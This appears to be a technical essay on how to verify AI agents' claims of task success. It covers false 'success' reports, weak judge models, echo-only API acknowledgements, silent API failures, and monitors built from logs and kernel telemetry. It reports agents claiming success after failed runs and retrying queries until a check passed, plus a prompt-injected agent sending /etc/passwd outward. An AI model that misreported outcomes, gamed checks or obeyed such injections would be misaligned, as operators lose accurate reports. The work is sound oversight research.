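Agents built on `react` or `plan_exec` wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail". The value of their status field is a pure echo, because an agent that finishes its run writes "success" whatever happened in the apps. A dashboard built on that value would show a 100% success rate among finished tasks. The field shows only whether the agent finished, since an agent that stopped halfway wrote nothing.

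The other two designs sometimes wrote "fail", and Advani restricted the analysis to them. Of the 1,879 failed runs in which they wrote a status, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success". The counts imply that all 454 "fail" entries were correct and that 589 of the 2,014 "success" entries were true. Like the processor's acknowledgement in the example of a thousand refunds, the status field raised no false alarms but missed most of the failures.

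The AppWorld runs used GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder. These models are several generations old, so 75.8% is not an estimate for current agents. The echo in `react` and `plan_exec` is still relevant, because an engineer can build the same fault into an agent that runs on any model.

### Why the judge models did poorly

Many operators have a second model read the transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested such judges with a measure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose a judge gives every run a suspicion score. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success has a higher score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half:

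AUROC = P(s_false > s_true) + ½ P(s_false = s_true).

A judge that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. A judge below 0.5 tends to rank the runs the wrong way round. Suppose a judge gives two lost refunds scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three genuine ones scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The lost refund has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a lost and a genuine refund, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

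On tau2-bench, Advani tested five judge models with several prompts on a sample that included about 95 false successes and 105 true ones. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading transcripts without the agent's closing message, scored 0.64. GPT-4o scored between 0.46 and 0.55, which is close to guessing.

Advani's explanation is that the judges relied on confident language. On a completeness scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs with confident closing messages 0.27 to 0.36 higher on average than runs in which the agent admitted failure, whatever the real outcome. Failures are therefore easy for a judge to catch when the agent admits them, but harder when the agent wrongly claims success, because the judge takes the confident wording as evidence.

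Neither removing the closing message nor adding information solved the problem. Advani gave some judges the full task specification, including the list of actions the agent should have taken. They could have compared that list with the tool calls, but Sonnet 4.5 still scored only 0.63. Wang's argument that no model can separate identical transcripts does not explain this result, because these judges had useful evidence and failed to use it. Stronger judges may do better on such cases, though Wang's limit would still apply to them.

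Human graders have similar trouble when their reference material is inadequate. Gurram had three annotators grade 100 runs using reference texts that described each task but didn't give the right answer. The annotators agreed unanimously on 91 runs. But among the runs that Gurram's program could check against the true tool outputs, the program disagreed with the annotators' majority on 18. The true outputs supported the program in 16 of these cases and the annotators in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool but had described a plausible result.

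A judge's verdict is better founded if someone supplies the missing fact. In OverclaimBench, the judge model received the agent's report and a measured list of the files the agent had and had not touched, so it only had to compare the two. A judge that receives the results of extra queries to the outside system can make a similar comparison.

Advani's AUROC of 0.54 for judges on AppWorld shows that their scores did not reveal which of the failed agents had claimed success. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task in each of 200 runs, of which 100 were false successes and 100 were honest failures. The right answer was "no" every time, so a perfect judge would have given every run the same score, and its AUROC would have been 0.5. The figure therefore does not show that judges fail to detect failure on AppWorld.

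### What the word-frequency classifiers learn

A much simpler program did better than the judges on tau2-bench. Advani trained a classifier on TF-IDF features, which count the words and word pairs in each run and give more weight to those that are rare in other runs. The classifier learns from labelled examples which words tend to accompany false success, and it never queries the simulated airline or shop. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data.

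On AppWorld, the same method reached 0.95 when applied to the sequence of API calls, but all of these runs had failed, so the classifier was predicting which failed agents would write "success". Long series of read-only calls predicted a false claim of success, while repeated attempts to place an order predicted an honest "fail". The state S from the previous section never varied in this data, so no signal could have carried information about it. The 0.95 is therefore evidence about how agents report their results, and only the tau2-bench figure is relevant to detecting failure.

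Even on tau2-bench, it is doubtful that the classifier measures the world. Its scores differ between failed and successful runs, so it meets the statistical criterion to some degree. But the scores depend on the world only indirectly, through the transcript. If someone deleted a refund from the simulated database and left the transcript unchanged, the score would stay the same.

Changing the wording of a report, however, can change the score even when the state of the world stays the same. Advani took 50 honest failures and had GPT-4o rewrite each closing message as a confident claim of completion, without changing the tool calls or the outcome. The classifier's verdict flipped in 10 of the 50. By Advani's definition, all 50 rewritten runs were false successes, but the classifier rated only those 10 as more likely false than true.

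A classifier that predicts failure from style and circumstance should do worse when those change, and this one did. These are its results on tau2-bench, using gradient-boosted decision trees. They omit the lowest published figure for the older data in the last row.

| What was new in the test data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing: same models, tasks and domains | 0.94 |
| The model | 0.91 |
| The tasks | 0.83 |
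| The domain (airline to retail, or the reverse) | 0.67 |
| The benchmark version and the models, two years newer | 0.73 |

A new model alone lowered the score only slightly on average, though it fell to 0.85 for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. A new domain removed most of the classifier's advantage over the best judge. If the shop trained such a classifier on refunds and then had its agent handle address changes, the score might drop unnoticed because the classifier would still produce high-confidence outputs. Advani also warns that an agent rewarded in training for evading the classifier would require further defences.

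The published figures make it hard to tell how much the classifier improves on judges in practice, because they imply that the two were tested on sets with very different shares of false successes. Advani reports that if reviewers check the 10% of runs with the highest scores, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. Precision, the share of flagged runs that really are false successes, is 50% for the classifier and 58% for the judge. The share of false successes in a test set equals the flag rate times the precision, divided by the share found, which gives about 7% for the classifier's set and 45% for the judge's. Even a perfect judge could find only 22% of the false successes in the second set by flagging a tenth of the runs. AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, so the classifier's 0.83 against the judge's 0.64 is a fairer comparison.

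Half of the classifier's flags at that setting were false alarms, and Advani recommends using it to choose which runs a person should check, not to decide what happened. Keeping it useful takes some upkeep. In the move between airline and retail, 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised a simpler logistic regression version to between 0.79 and 0.83. The same examples made the decision trees worse, bringing them close to guessing. For the shop, a labelled example is a refund that someone has already looked up in the processor's ledger.

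## Reading tool return values and API acknowledgements

When the shop's agent calls `issue_refund`, only the reply can add information from the ledger to the transcript. But the processor's server can fill each field of the reply from the request, its own clock, its working memory or the ledger, so even a detailed reply may contain nothing from the ledger.

### A refund reply, field by field

Suppose the processor answers the request for $120 on order 8841 with the values in this table.

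| Field | What must have happened | How it could appear with the ledger unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Status code: 200 | The server produced a reply and classed it as a success | The server replies before it writes to the ledger |
| Order: 8841 | The server read the request | The server copies the number from the request |
| Amount: $120 | The server read the request | The server copies the amount from the request |
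| Refund ID: `rf_72c1` | The server generated an ID | The server generates the ID first, and the write then fails |
| Time: 14:02:11 | The server read its clock | The time is when the request arrived |
| Version: 7 | The server found version 6 of the order's record | The server adds one in memory, and the write then fails |
| New balance: $4,310 | The server found an old balance of $4,430 | The server subtracts $120 in memory, and the write then fails |

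Any of these values could appear without a refund. The order number and amount are the weakest evidence, because the agent supplied both. They are stronger evidence when they differ from the request. If the agent requests a $120 refund and the reply gives $100, because the shop had already refunded $20, the server has at least looked up the order.

The agent could not have known the refund ID in advance, so the ID shows that something other than the agent handled the call, but not that the ledger has an entry under that ID. Even an ID from the ledger's own database is not proof, because databases such as PostgreSQL do not roll back a sequence number when the write that used it fails. A monitor can still use the ID to look for the refund later.

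The new balance is weaker evidence than it looks. It appears nowhere in the request, but a server can calculate it from the old balance and the requested amount. The field then depends on the state of the ledger before the refund, but it is only an echo with respect to the refund itself. A balance that the server reads after the refund is better evidence, but other transactions also change it. If a $50 sale arrives at the same moment, the balance will be $4,360 instead of $4,310. If a colleague refunds another customer $120, the balance will fall by the expected amount even without a refund on order 8841. Version numbers have the same weakness, since any change to the record raises them.

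The same fields are good evidence of the refund if the server builds the reply from a ledger entry it has already permanently recorded. The reply may look identical either way, so an engineer has to find out how the processor's server builds it.

### What common acknowledgements promise

RFC 9110, the standard for HTTP, defines the status codes that web APIs return. A code of 200 means the request succeeded, but what counts as success depends on the kind of request. For POST, the usual method for an action like a refund, the body of a 200 reply gives either the result of the action or its status. A server can therefore return 200 with the word "queued" in the body.

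A code of 201 means the server has created something with its own web address. The reply typically describes the new item and links to it, according to the standard's text on the documentation site parlov. This is a stronger assurance than 200, but the new item may be, for example, a refund request marked "pending" rather than a ledger entry.

An HTTP 202 status code means the server has accepted the request but not finished processing it. The HTTP standard, quoted in *2××*, describes this reply as "intentionally noncommittal" and states that the server may never act on the request. HTTP has no way to send another status code later, so the reply should point to a page where the client can follow progress. If a monitor records the 202 without checking that page, it has only an acknowledgement of the request.

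The standard is more useful on PUT, the method for storing content at a given address. According to Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022), in *PUT*, a successful reply suggests that a later read will return equivalent content, but does not guarantee it, partly because another client may change the content in the meantime. The reply may also include a validator, which is a label for one version of the content, such as a modification date or a short code called an ETag. RFC 9110 forbids the server to include one unless it saved the content exactly as it arrived and the validator describes the saved version.

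If an agent stores a file with PUT and receives an ETag, it can conclude that the server saved the file unchanged, provided the server follows the HTTP standard. A noncompliant server could calculate the ETag from the incoming request and send it before saving anything. A missing ETag proves little, since many servers never send one.

When a mail server accepts a complete message from another server, it replies with the code 250. Under the mail standard, *RFC 5321 SMTP* (Klensin, 2008), it is then responsible for delivering the message or passing it on, and must report a failure if it cannot. Delivery may happen later, and the server cannot withdraw the 250, so it reports a failure in a separate email to the sender's address. If the shop's agent can send mail but nobody reads the mailbox at that address, the transcript will show that the agent sent the customer a confirmation email, whether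 or not she received it.

Many agents send mail through a provider's web API, which may return 200 or 202 before the provider has contacted the customer's mail server.

File writes have similar stages, even on one computer. A program may first hold new text in its own memory. It then passes the text to the operating system, which usually keeps it in memory for a while before writing it to disk. On Linux and similar systems, the `fsync` call makes the operating system write the file to disk and waits for the disk to report that it has finished.

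| Last step to succeed | Can other programs read the new text? | Does it survive a power cut? |
|---|---|---|
| The program holds the text in its own memory | No | No |
| The operating system accepts the write | Yes | Perhaps not |
| `fsync` returns without an error | Yes | Yes, if the disk reports honestly |

For a new file, the program also has to flush the folder that lists it, or the name can disappear even if the contents reached the disk. Reading the file back cannot distinguish the last two rows, because the operating system will return the new text from memory. Whether the difference matters depends on the postcondition. A coding agent that edits a file and runs the tests needs only the second row, but a payment processor should not confirm a refund before the third.

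### The error flag in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software. An MCP tool's result can include a flag called `isError`, and monitoring programs often count the calls in which it is false.

According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the error flag is set to true for failures of an outside API, invalid inputs such as a date in the wrong format, and violations of business rules. A refund larger than the order would violate a business rule. Unknown tools, malformed requests and server errors produce a separate protocol error instead, which the harness might not show to the model, so a monitor that counts only flags will miss them.

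The tool's code decides whether to set the flag. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* explains that in the protocol's TypeScript library, the code can return `isError: true` or raise an exception, which the library converts into the same result. If the flag is false, the tool's code finished without reporting a problem. For example, if `issue_refund` treats every code from 200 to 299 as success, the flag will be false when the processor returns a 202. The flag will also be false if the tool's code catches an exception and returns an ordinary sentence such as "The refund could not be completed."

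The reference pages give the flag a stronger meaning. For the C# library, Model Context Protocol's *Class CallToolResult* defines a value of false as successful execution. For the PHP library, Model Context Protocol's *CallToolResult implements ResultInterface* treats a missing flag as false, and therefore as success.

A missing error flag can also mean the work is unfinished. The July specification lets a server reply that it needs more input before it can complete the call, and its example of this reply has no error flag. The C# library has experimental support for long-running tasks, in which the first reply may describe only the new task and the client fetches the real result later. A dashboard that counts every call without an error as completed would include both.

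A small tool in the TypeScript documentation shows how little the wording of a reply reveals. Given the ID of an existing note, the tool deletes the note and replies with, for example, `Deleted "welcome"`. If the note doesn't exist, the tool raises an error. The ID in the reply is an echo of the request, but whether the tool returns that reply or an error depends on the stored notes. If a programmer removed the check that the note exists, the tool would give the same reply whether or not it had deleted anything.

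MCP also lets a tool declare the structure of its results, which the harness should check. This check can confirm that the refund's amount is a number, but not that anyone received the refund. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a system that keeps a record of "trusted" facts. It adds a tool's reply to the record only if the reply meets a contract covering its structure, data types, permitted values and consistency with the facts already there. With GPT-5.2 on ToolBench, a benchmark of more than 16,000 APIs, ToolGate's task completion rate was 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method.

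These contracts catch malformed and implausible replies, but ToolGate checks its postcondition against the reply, and the postcondition for order 8841 concerns the ledger. If a tool returned a well-formed "succeeded" and the processor then lost the refund, the reply would still pass the contract, and ToolGate would record it as trusted.

### Read calls that answer a different question

An engineer who distrusts acknowledgements will probably add a call that reads the ledger. Read calls can also mislead, because an API may ignore part of the query. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) studies this problem and presents a defence called SilentGuard. A silent failure is a call that returns a success status without doing what the agent asked or answering its query.

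The researchers first surveyed 15 public research APIs. They sent each one an unfiltered query, a correctly filtered query, and two or three with a plausible mistake in the filter's name. For example, they tried `organism=human` on the gene database of NCBI, a US government centre for biological data, which requires `human[orgn]` inside the search term. Ten of the 15 APIs ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count with a status of 200 and no warning.

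| API | Count with the misnamed filter | Correct count | Times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (chemical compounds) | 2,921,148 | 4,225 | 691 |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 55,460 | 666 | 83 |
| NCBI gene | 37,885 | 1,567 | 24 |
| GBIF (biodiversity records) | 31,660 | 11,681 | 3 |

Other mistakes had similar effects. When a query requested more records than the page limit allowed, six of the 14 APIs that the researchers could test for this returned fewer records without an error. Three APIs ignored a filter when its value contained a typo, such as a bad date. Eleven of the 15 APIs had at least one silent fault, and the other four rejected the misnamed filters with an error.

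The wrong counts are measurements, not echoes. ChEMBL's figure of 2.9 million changes as the database grows, but it isn't the count the query was meant to return. The same fault could defeat a check on the refund. Suppose the processor's API expects `order_id` and the monitor sends `order_no=8841`. If the API ignores the unknown filter, it will report all 3,200 of the shop's refunds. A monitor that only tests whether the count is above zero will then confirm every refund, including the lost ones.

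### Two checks, with small numbers

SilentGuard sends extra queries whose answers must fit together if the API works. Its main check, the count identity, uses the fact that every record either meets a condition or does not. Let N be the count that the API returns, A one condition and B another. Then

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

Suppose the processor holds 200 refunds, of which 50 are in dollars and 10 have failed. Six of the failed refunds are in dollars. The agent requests the number of failed dollar refunds, and the harness adds two queries.

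| How the API behaves | Dollar, failed | Dollar, not failed | Sum | Dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It works | 6 | 44 | 50 | 50 |
| It ignores the status filter | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| It never reports more than 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| It adds one to every count | 7 | 45 | 52 | 51 |

The sum matches the last column only when the API works. But testing one condition is not enough. If the API ignores the currency filter, it returns 10 failed refunds, 190 that did not fail, and 200 for the query "dollar". Since 10 and 190 add up to 200, the check passes even though the answer, 10, is wrong. SilentGuard therefore repeats the test for each condition. To test the currency condition, it adds the results for failed refunds in dollars and failed refunds "not in dollars", and compares the sum with the total number of failed refunds, which is 10. The API ignores the currency and returns 10 for both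 queries, so the sum is 20 and the check fails. A query with three conditions needs six extra queries.

The value-swap check is simpler. The harness changes a filter's value and sends the query again. If the count stays the same, the API probably ignored the filter. In the survey, this exposed 26 of the 28 ignored filter names. For the shop, `order_no=8841` and `order_no=8842` would both return 3,200. A nonexistent order number is a better second value because its correct count is zero, whereas two orders with one refund each would return equal counts even from a working API.

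Both checks are reliable only if the data doesn't change between queries. If a new refund arrives between two queries, a working API may fail the count identity, or an API that ignores the filter may pass the value swap. The count identity also requires every record to have a value in the filtered field. If two of the dollar refunds have no status, a database may leave them out of both "failed" and "not failed", and the two counts will add up to 48 instead of 50.

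### Warning the agent or withholding the number

To test how agents handle silent faults, Dip and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentOrchBench. In each of its 36 tasks, an agent must find how many of 400 catalogue records meet two or three conditions. The agent queries a local server that returns only a count, so it cannot inspect the records. The researchers made the server fail in six ways, always with a status of 200. If the agent repeated a query, the server failed in the same way again. They ran seven open-weight models twice on each task under each fault, and twice with no fault.

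Some arrangements added a judge, a separate model that rated each result as trustworthy or suspect. The judge saw either the reply alone or both the reply and the results of the harness's extra queries. The first three columns of figures show the share of runs with a fault.

| What the harness did | Wrong | Correct | "Cannot be determined" | Correct when there was no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
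| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Passed on the opinion of a judge without the extra queries | 71.7% | 16.3% | 11.9% | 80.7% |
| Blocked what that judge rejected | 70.8% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 83.7% |
| Passed on the opinion of a judge with the extra queries | 71.2% | 17.4% | 11.4% | 86.5% |
| Blocked what that judge rejected | 6.1% | 3.5% | 90.4% | 81.7% |
| Warned the agent that a count had failed the check | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
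| Gave the same warning and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

Without the extra queries, the judge had no evidence that a count was wrong, since a wrong count looks like a right one. This is the limit Wang described for identical transcripts. Blocking the results this judge rejected made almost no difference. With the extra queries, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs. But when the harness passed on the judge's verdict without blocking the result, the agents still reported the flagged number in 77.4% of the flagged runs.

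The agents had noticed the warnings. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers they gave after a warning mentioned it. They seem to have assumed they had to give a number. A short instruction allowing them to answer that the count could not be determined reduced wrong answers to 18.2%, though this ranged from 0% to 59% across models. The same instruction had almost no effect when there was no warning.

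Hiding the failed count was also important. In a variant where the harness accepted only counts that had passed the check but left the failed count visible, wrong answers reached 24.8% for one open model. In about half of the wrong answers across the seven models, the agent had kept trying new queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count even though it answered a different question.

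More capable models were not safer by default. Without any protection, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 89.4% of faulty runs, more than the other two GPT-5.6 models tested. With a warning, Sol's rate fell to 11.3%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose slightly, from 59.0% to 63.2%. Telling all three models to run the check themselves cut wrong answers to 4.5% on average, but it also cut their accuracy on fault-free tasks from 92.1% to 20.4%. With SilentGuard, wrong answers stayed between 0.0% and 1.4%, and accuracy on fault-free tasks was 98.1%.

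### What withholding costs

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by withholding answers. Under a fault, 95.8% of its runs ended without a number, and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Many of the lost answers were in runs with a fault that broke only queries containing "not". In these runs, the agent's original count was usually right, but the harness withheld it because its own extra queries failed.

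The drawback looks smaller when most calls work. The researchers calculated that if faults affected a quarter of tasks, unprotected agents would answer 90% of tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67% and get 3.3% wrong. Out of 1,000 tasks, SilentGuard would reduce wrong answers from roughly 220 to 20 and right answers from roughly 680 to 650.

In a test on nine real public APIs, agents received documentation with one wrong filter name. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. A much simpler check, which rejects any request with a parameter missing from the API's published list, did just as well alone, with 21.0% wrong. An agent that receives an error can correct the name, whereas one that receives a plausible count has no reason to try. The parameter check fails if the name is right and the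 value is wrong. When the documentation for iNaturalist, a wildlife database, gave the wrong date format, every answer under this check was wrong. SilentGuard cut that to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of its answers were correct.

The count identity also misses any error that is consistent with itself. Suppose a search for refunds paid by "card" also matches "card-reader". The API counts 30 refunds as "card" and 20 as "not card", which add up to the correct total of 50, although only 25 were paid by card. After finishing the method, the researchers wrote six new fault types and ran the harness on them without a model. SilentGuard released 53 wrong counts in 216 tasks, all from faults that did not trigger the check. They also built a server that returned false but consistent answers, and the full check caught only 2.8% of them. Queries to the same API cannot expose false answers that are perfectly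 consistent, so a monitor that has to detect them needs an independent record, written by a system that the agent and its harness do not control.

Automatic repair was riskier than withholding the count. In the repair variant, the harness recounted by another route and released the result if that route passed its own check. On the new fault types, this produced 79 correct counts, compared with SilentGuard's 41, but also 102 wrong ones, 49 of which were labelled "verified".

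All these experiments concern reading data. For a write, such as a refund, the researchers suggest the harness could check whether a later read returns the new value, but they did not test this.

### When a model writes the tool's reply

Some tests of agents have no ledger, so a tool's reply cannot be a measurement of one. Building a realistic simulated system takes a lot of work. AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps that Advani used, took about 100,000 lines of code and 14 months to build. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes proxy state-based evaluation, a method from the payment company PayPal that takes less work. Language models play the customer, the tools and the database.

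Each test starts from a written scenario with the customer's goal, the initial facts about the account and the result that the agent should achieve. When the agent calls a tool, a model writes the reply:

r = f(s₀, s̃, q).

Here q is the agent's request, s₀ the initial facts, and s̃ the proxy state, a guess at what the database would now contain. Another model infers the proxy state from the record of the conversation and the tool calls. After a write, such as adding $200 to a balance, this model changes the proxy state only if the tool's reply indicates success. A judge model then compares the final proxy state and the agent's messages with the expected result.

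In the simulation, the reply comes first and the proxy state follows from it, whereas in a real system the ledger changes first and the reply may or may not reflect the change. If the simulated processor replies that it has refunded $120, the proxy state will contain the refund. The processor cannot accept a refund and then lose it, unless the model that tracks the state makes a mistake. An agent that reports a false success because it repeats a false reply will therefore pass.

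The tool model's replies can also echo the agent's request. The rules let the model use any information in the request, and the researchers count a reply as a hallucination only if neither the initial facts nor the request supports it. If an agent wrongly described order 8841 as a card payment and the tool model repeated this, the reply would not count as a hallucination. By this definition, the researchers found hallucinations in 1.33% of runs.

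The method can still test much of what an agent does, such as whether it asks the customer for missing details, chooses the right tool, fills in the right amount and responds sensibly to an error. On 51 test scenarios, stronger models generally completed more tasks. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort completed 85.8%, and a much smaller Qwen model completed 65.6%. Training the Qwen model on GPT-5's successful runs raised its score to 77.3%, and it still outperformed the untrained version when the researchers used different models to run the simulation and the grading.

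The absolute scores are less certain. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, GPT-5's completion rate was 75.8%, ten points lower. The researchers report that the judge agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time, but their detailed results show 94.7% agreement for each of two kinds of hallucination and only 82.7% for whether the agent achieved the goal. They describe this figure as the share of 50 conversations on which two experts and the judge all agreed, which is a stricter standard than agreement with one expert. But any share of 50 conversations is a multiple of 2%, so the figure must have been calculated some other way.

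People also checked 50 sampled changes in the inferred states and judged 92% correct. They could compare the states only with the scenario and the transcript, because there was no other record. Testing whether an agent notices a lost refund would require a simulated ledger kept in ordinary code, where an entry can be missing even though the reply is "succeeded".

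## Reading logs, traces and system telemetry

When the shop's agent refunds order 8841, several programs may write an entry about it. To use these entries as evidence, an operator has to know what triggers each one. An entry is good evidence of the event that triggered it, but much weaker evidence of anything that should have happened afterwards.

| Record | Writer | What triggers an entry | What an entry for order 8841 shows |
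|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's notes | The model | The model chooses to write one | The model described a refund |
| Harness trace | The harness | The harness runs a tool call and gets a reply | The request, and perhaps the reply |
| Model provider's log | The company that hosts the model | The harness sends the model its context, or the model answers | A second copy of the request and the reply |
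| Operating-system events | The kernel of the shop's computer | A process starts, opens a file or uses the network | A process sent data to the processor |
| Gateway log | A server that all outgoing requests must pass | A request passes through | The request left the shop |
| Processor's ledger | The processor | The refund posts | The refund |

All of these records except the last could exist for a refund that the processor accepted and then lost. They are listed from nearest the agent to farthest, and the later ones are mostly closer to the effect. The model provider's log is an exception. A different company writes it, but it is no closer to the ledger than the harness trace.

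The distance between a record and the effect also depends on the action. When an agent edits a local file, the kernel makes the change, so kernel events are as close to the effect as a record can be. An email gateway's log is just as close for a rule about which emails may leave a company.

### What a standard trace holds

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for software telemetry. A trace consists of spans, each recording one operation and its duration. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each tool call that the harness runs. For the refund, the span's main fields would look like this:

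| Field | Value | When the harness should record it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | `execute_tool` | Always |
| Tool name | `issue_refund` | By default |
| Call identifier | The ID from the model's call | By default, if available |
| Error type | Absent | Only if the operation ended in an error |
| Arguments | Order 8841, $120 | Only if the operator opts in |
| Result | "ok" | Only if the operator opts in |

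With the default settings, the span shows that the harness ran `issue_refund` without an error, but not the order or the amount. Turning on both optional fields adds the request and the reply, but the span still has no field for an observed effect.

The longer list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* doesn't either. It covers model settings, token counts, retrieved documents and an evaluator's score. The project has since moved these definitions to a separate repository, so later versions may differ.

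A trace can still contain a measurement of the world state. If the harness calls a second tool that reads the ledger, that call gets its own span, and the span's result field holds the reading. An engineer can also add a custom field for the reading. But the spans for a write and a read have the same form, so a monitor needs a list of the tools that read the world state.

### What the harness leaves out

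The harness also determines which events reach its trace. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework wrote it, and the other thirteen had no such log.

The SWE-agent harness omitted events from its records without anyone tampering with it. It accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, its records lacked tool calls that the model had made.

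SWE-agent never ran the refused calls, so leaving them out of the record hides no change in the world. The omission would matter to a misconduct monitor, because the record would not show a model attempting something forbidden in a refused reply. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

Careful reading does not reliably expose a false record. The researchers made one edit to each of 115 records, removing, changing or adding text, and asked readers whether each record had been tampered with.

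| Reader | Altered records flagged | Originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

The models also overestimated how much of their evidence came from sources other than the agent. Each model had to quote the passages behind its answers and label who wrote them. A mechanical rule classified between 41% and 69% of the quotations as resting on something other than the agent's own words. The models' labels put that share 18 to 55 percentage points higher.

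Dai and colleagues then kept a second log outside the harness. A proxy copied everything that passed between the harness and the model, and another program logged the processes that started and the files that changed. A script compared this log with the harness's record, counting entries found only in the outside log as omissions and entries found only in the harness's record as inventions or changes. Using rules fixed before the runs, the script caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

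A copy of the model's traffic can still contain false information. In another experiment, the researchers changed the output of failing software tests to "passed" before it reached either the model or the harness's record. The copied traffic contained the false result, and a model that read it was misled. The process log showed the real result in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, because it held the exit code from the test process itself.

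The same limit applies to the model provider's log. For 708 model calls, the provider's stored copies matched the outside log byte for byte, which is good evidence that nobody had altered the outside log. But if a tool returns "ok" for a refund that was lost, the provider stores "ok" too.

### Watching from the kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that starts processes, opens files and handles the network. A program must use a system call to request any of these operations. On Linux, an administrator can use eBPF to attach small monitoring programs to these calls without changing the software being monitored.

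*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to monitor agents at two boundaries. One set of probes attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic, `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, and copies the agent's conversation with the model in readable form. Another set records system calls that start programs, open files and make connections.

AgentSight then has to link each action to the model reply that led to it. It tracks the processes the agent started, looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and matches file names, web addresses and commands in the reply against the system calls. A second model checks the combined trace for signs of trouble. Monitoring added an average of 2.9% to the running time on three coding tasks.

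System telemetry exposes actions that never appear as tool calls. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send the file `/etc/passwd` to an outside server during a software build. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence, from fetching the page to sending the file. A shop could catch an agent the same way if it contacted the payment processor from the command line instead of through `issue_refund`.

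AgentSight loses track of actions that happen much later or in a process the agent did not start. For example, an agent might write a script, schedule it to run every hour, and exit before the system's scheduler runs it. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by attaching labels to the things an agent touches.

1. When the agent sends the model a new prompt, AgentLoupe gives the conversation a number and labels the process with it.
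2. When the labelled process writes the script, the file gets the same label.
3. When the scheduler opens the script an hour later, the label passes to the scheduler's process, and from there to any program it starts.
4. When that program makes a network connection, the connection gets the label too.

In a test with a malicious script of this kind, AgentLoupe traced the later connection back to the conversation that produced the script. AgentLoupe increased the running time of three tasks by between 4.5% and 8.0%. Bao and colleagues tested only two such cases and have not measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread.

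For local actions, kernel events can be measurements. A system call returns an error if the kernel could not carry out the request. The monitor has to save that return value, because a probe at the start of a call fires before the kernel acts. On Linux, a trace that covered directory creation and its return values would have shown whether a `mkdir` like the one in the Gemini CLI incident had failed, even if the harness dropped the error.

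To issue a refund, the harness encrypts the request and passes it to the kernel of the shop's computer, which sends it. Telemetry from that kernel covers only the encrypted bytes and the incoming reply, so a refund that the payment processor accepts and then loses can leave the same trace as a successful one. A recorded network write is evidence that the request left the computer, which the agent's report can't establish, but with respect to the ledger it is still an echo of the request.

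### Sealing a log

Operators often protect logs against tampering with a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it:

prev(i) = H(entry i−1).

If someone later changes $120 to $12 in one entry, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every later fingerprint to hide the change, so an outside party has to hold at least one of the originals for comparison.

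*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system of this kind built for agents. It reduces each batch of entries to a single fingerprint, which it combines with the previous batch's and publishes on a blockchain. Anyone with an entry and a short list of intermediate fingerprints can check that the entry belongs to a published batch. In tests on synthetic workloads, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms.

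The protection covers only what reaches the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, and accept that once an attacker controls the computer, the system cannot guarantee that new entries are reliable. The write-time test by Dai and colleagues shows the same weakness. They gave a harness a hash chain and made it write false records, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them. Comparing the records with the outside log revealed the false records in all 28.

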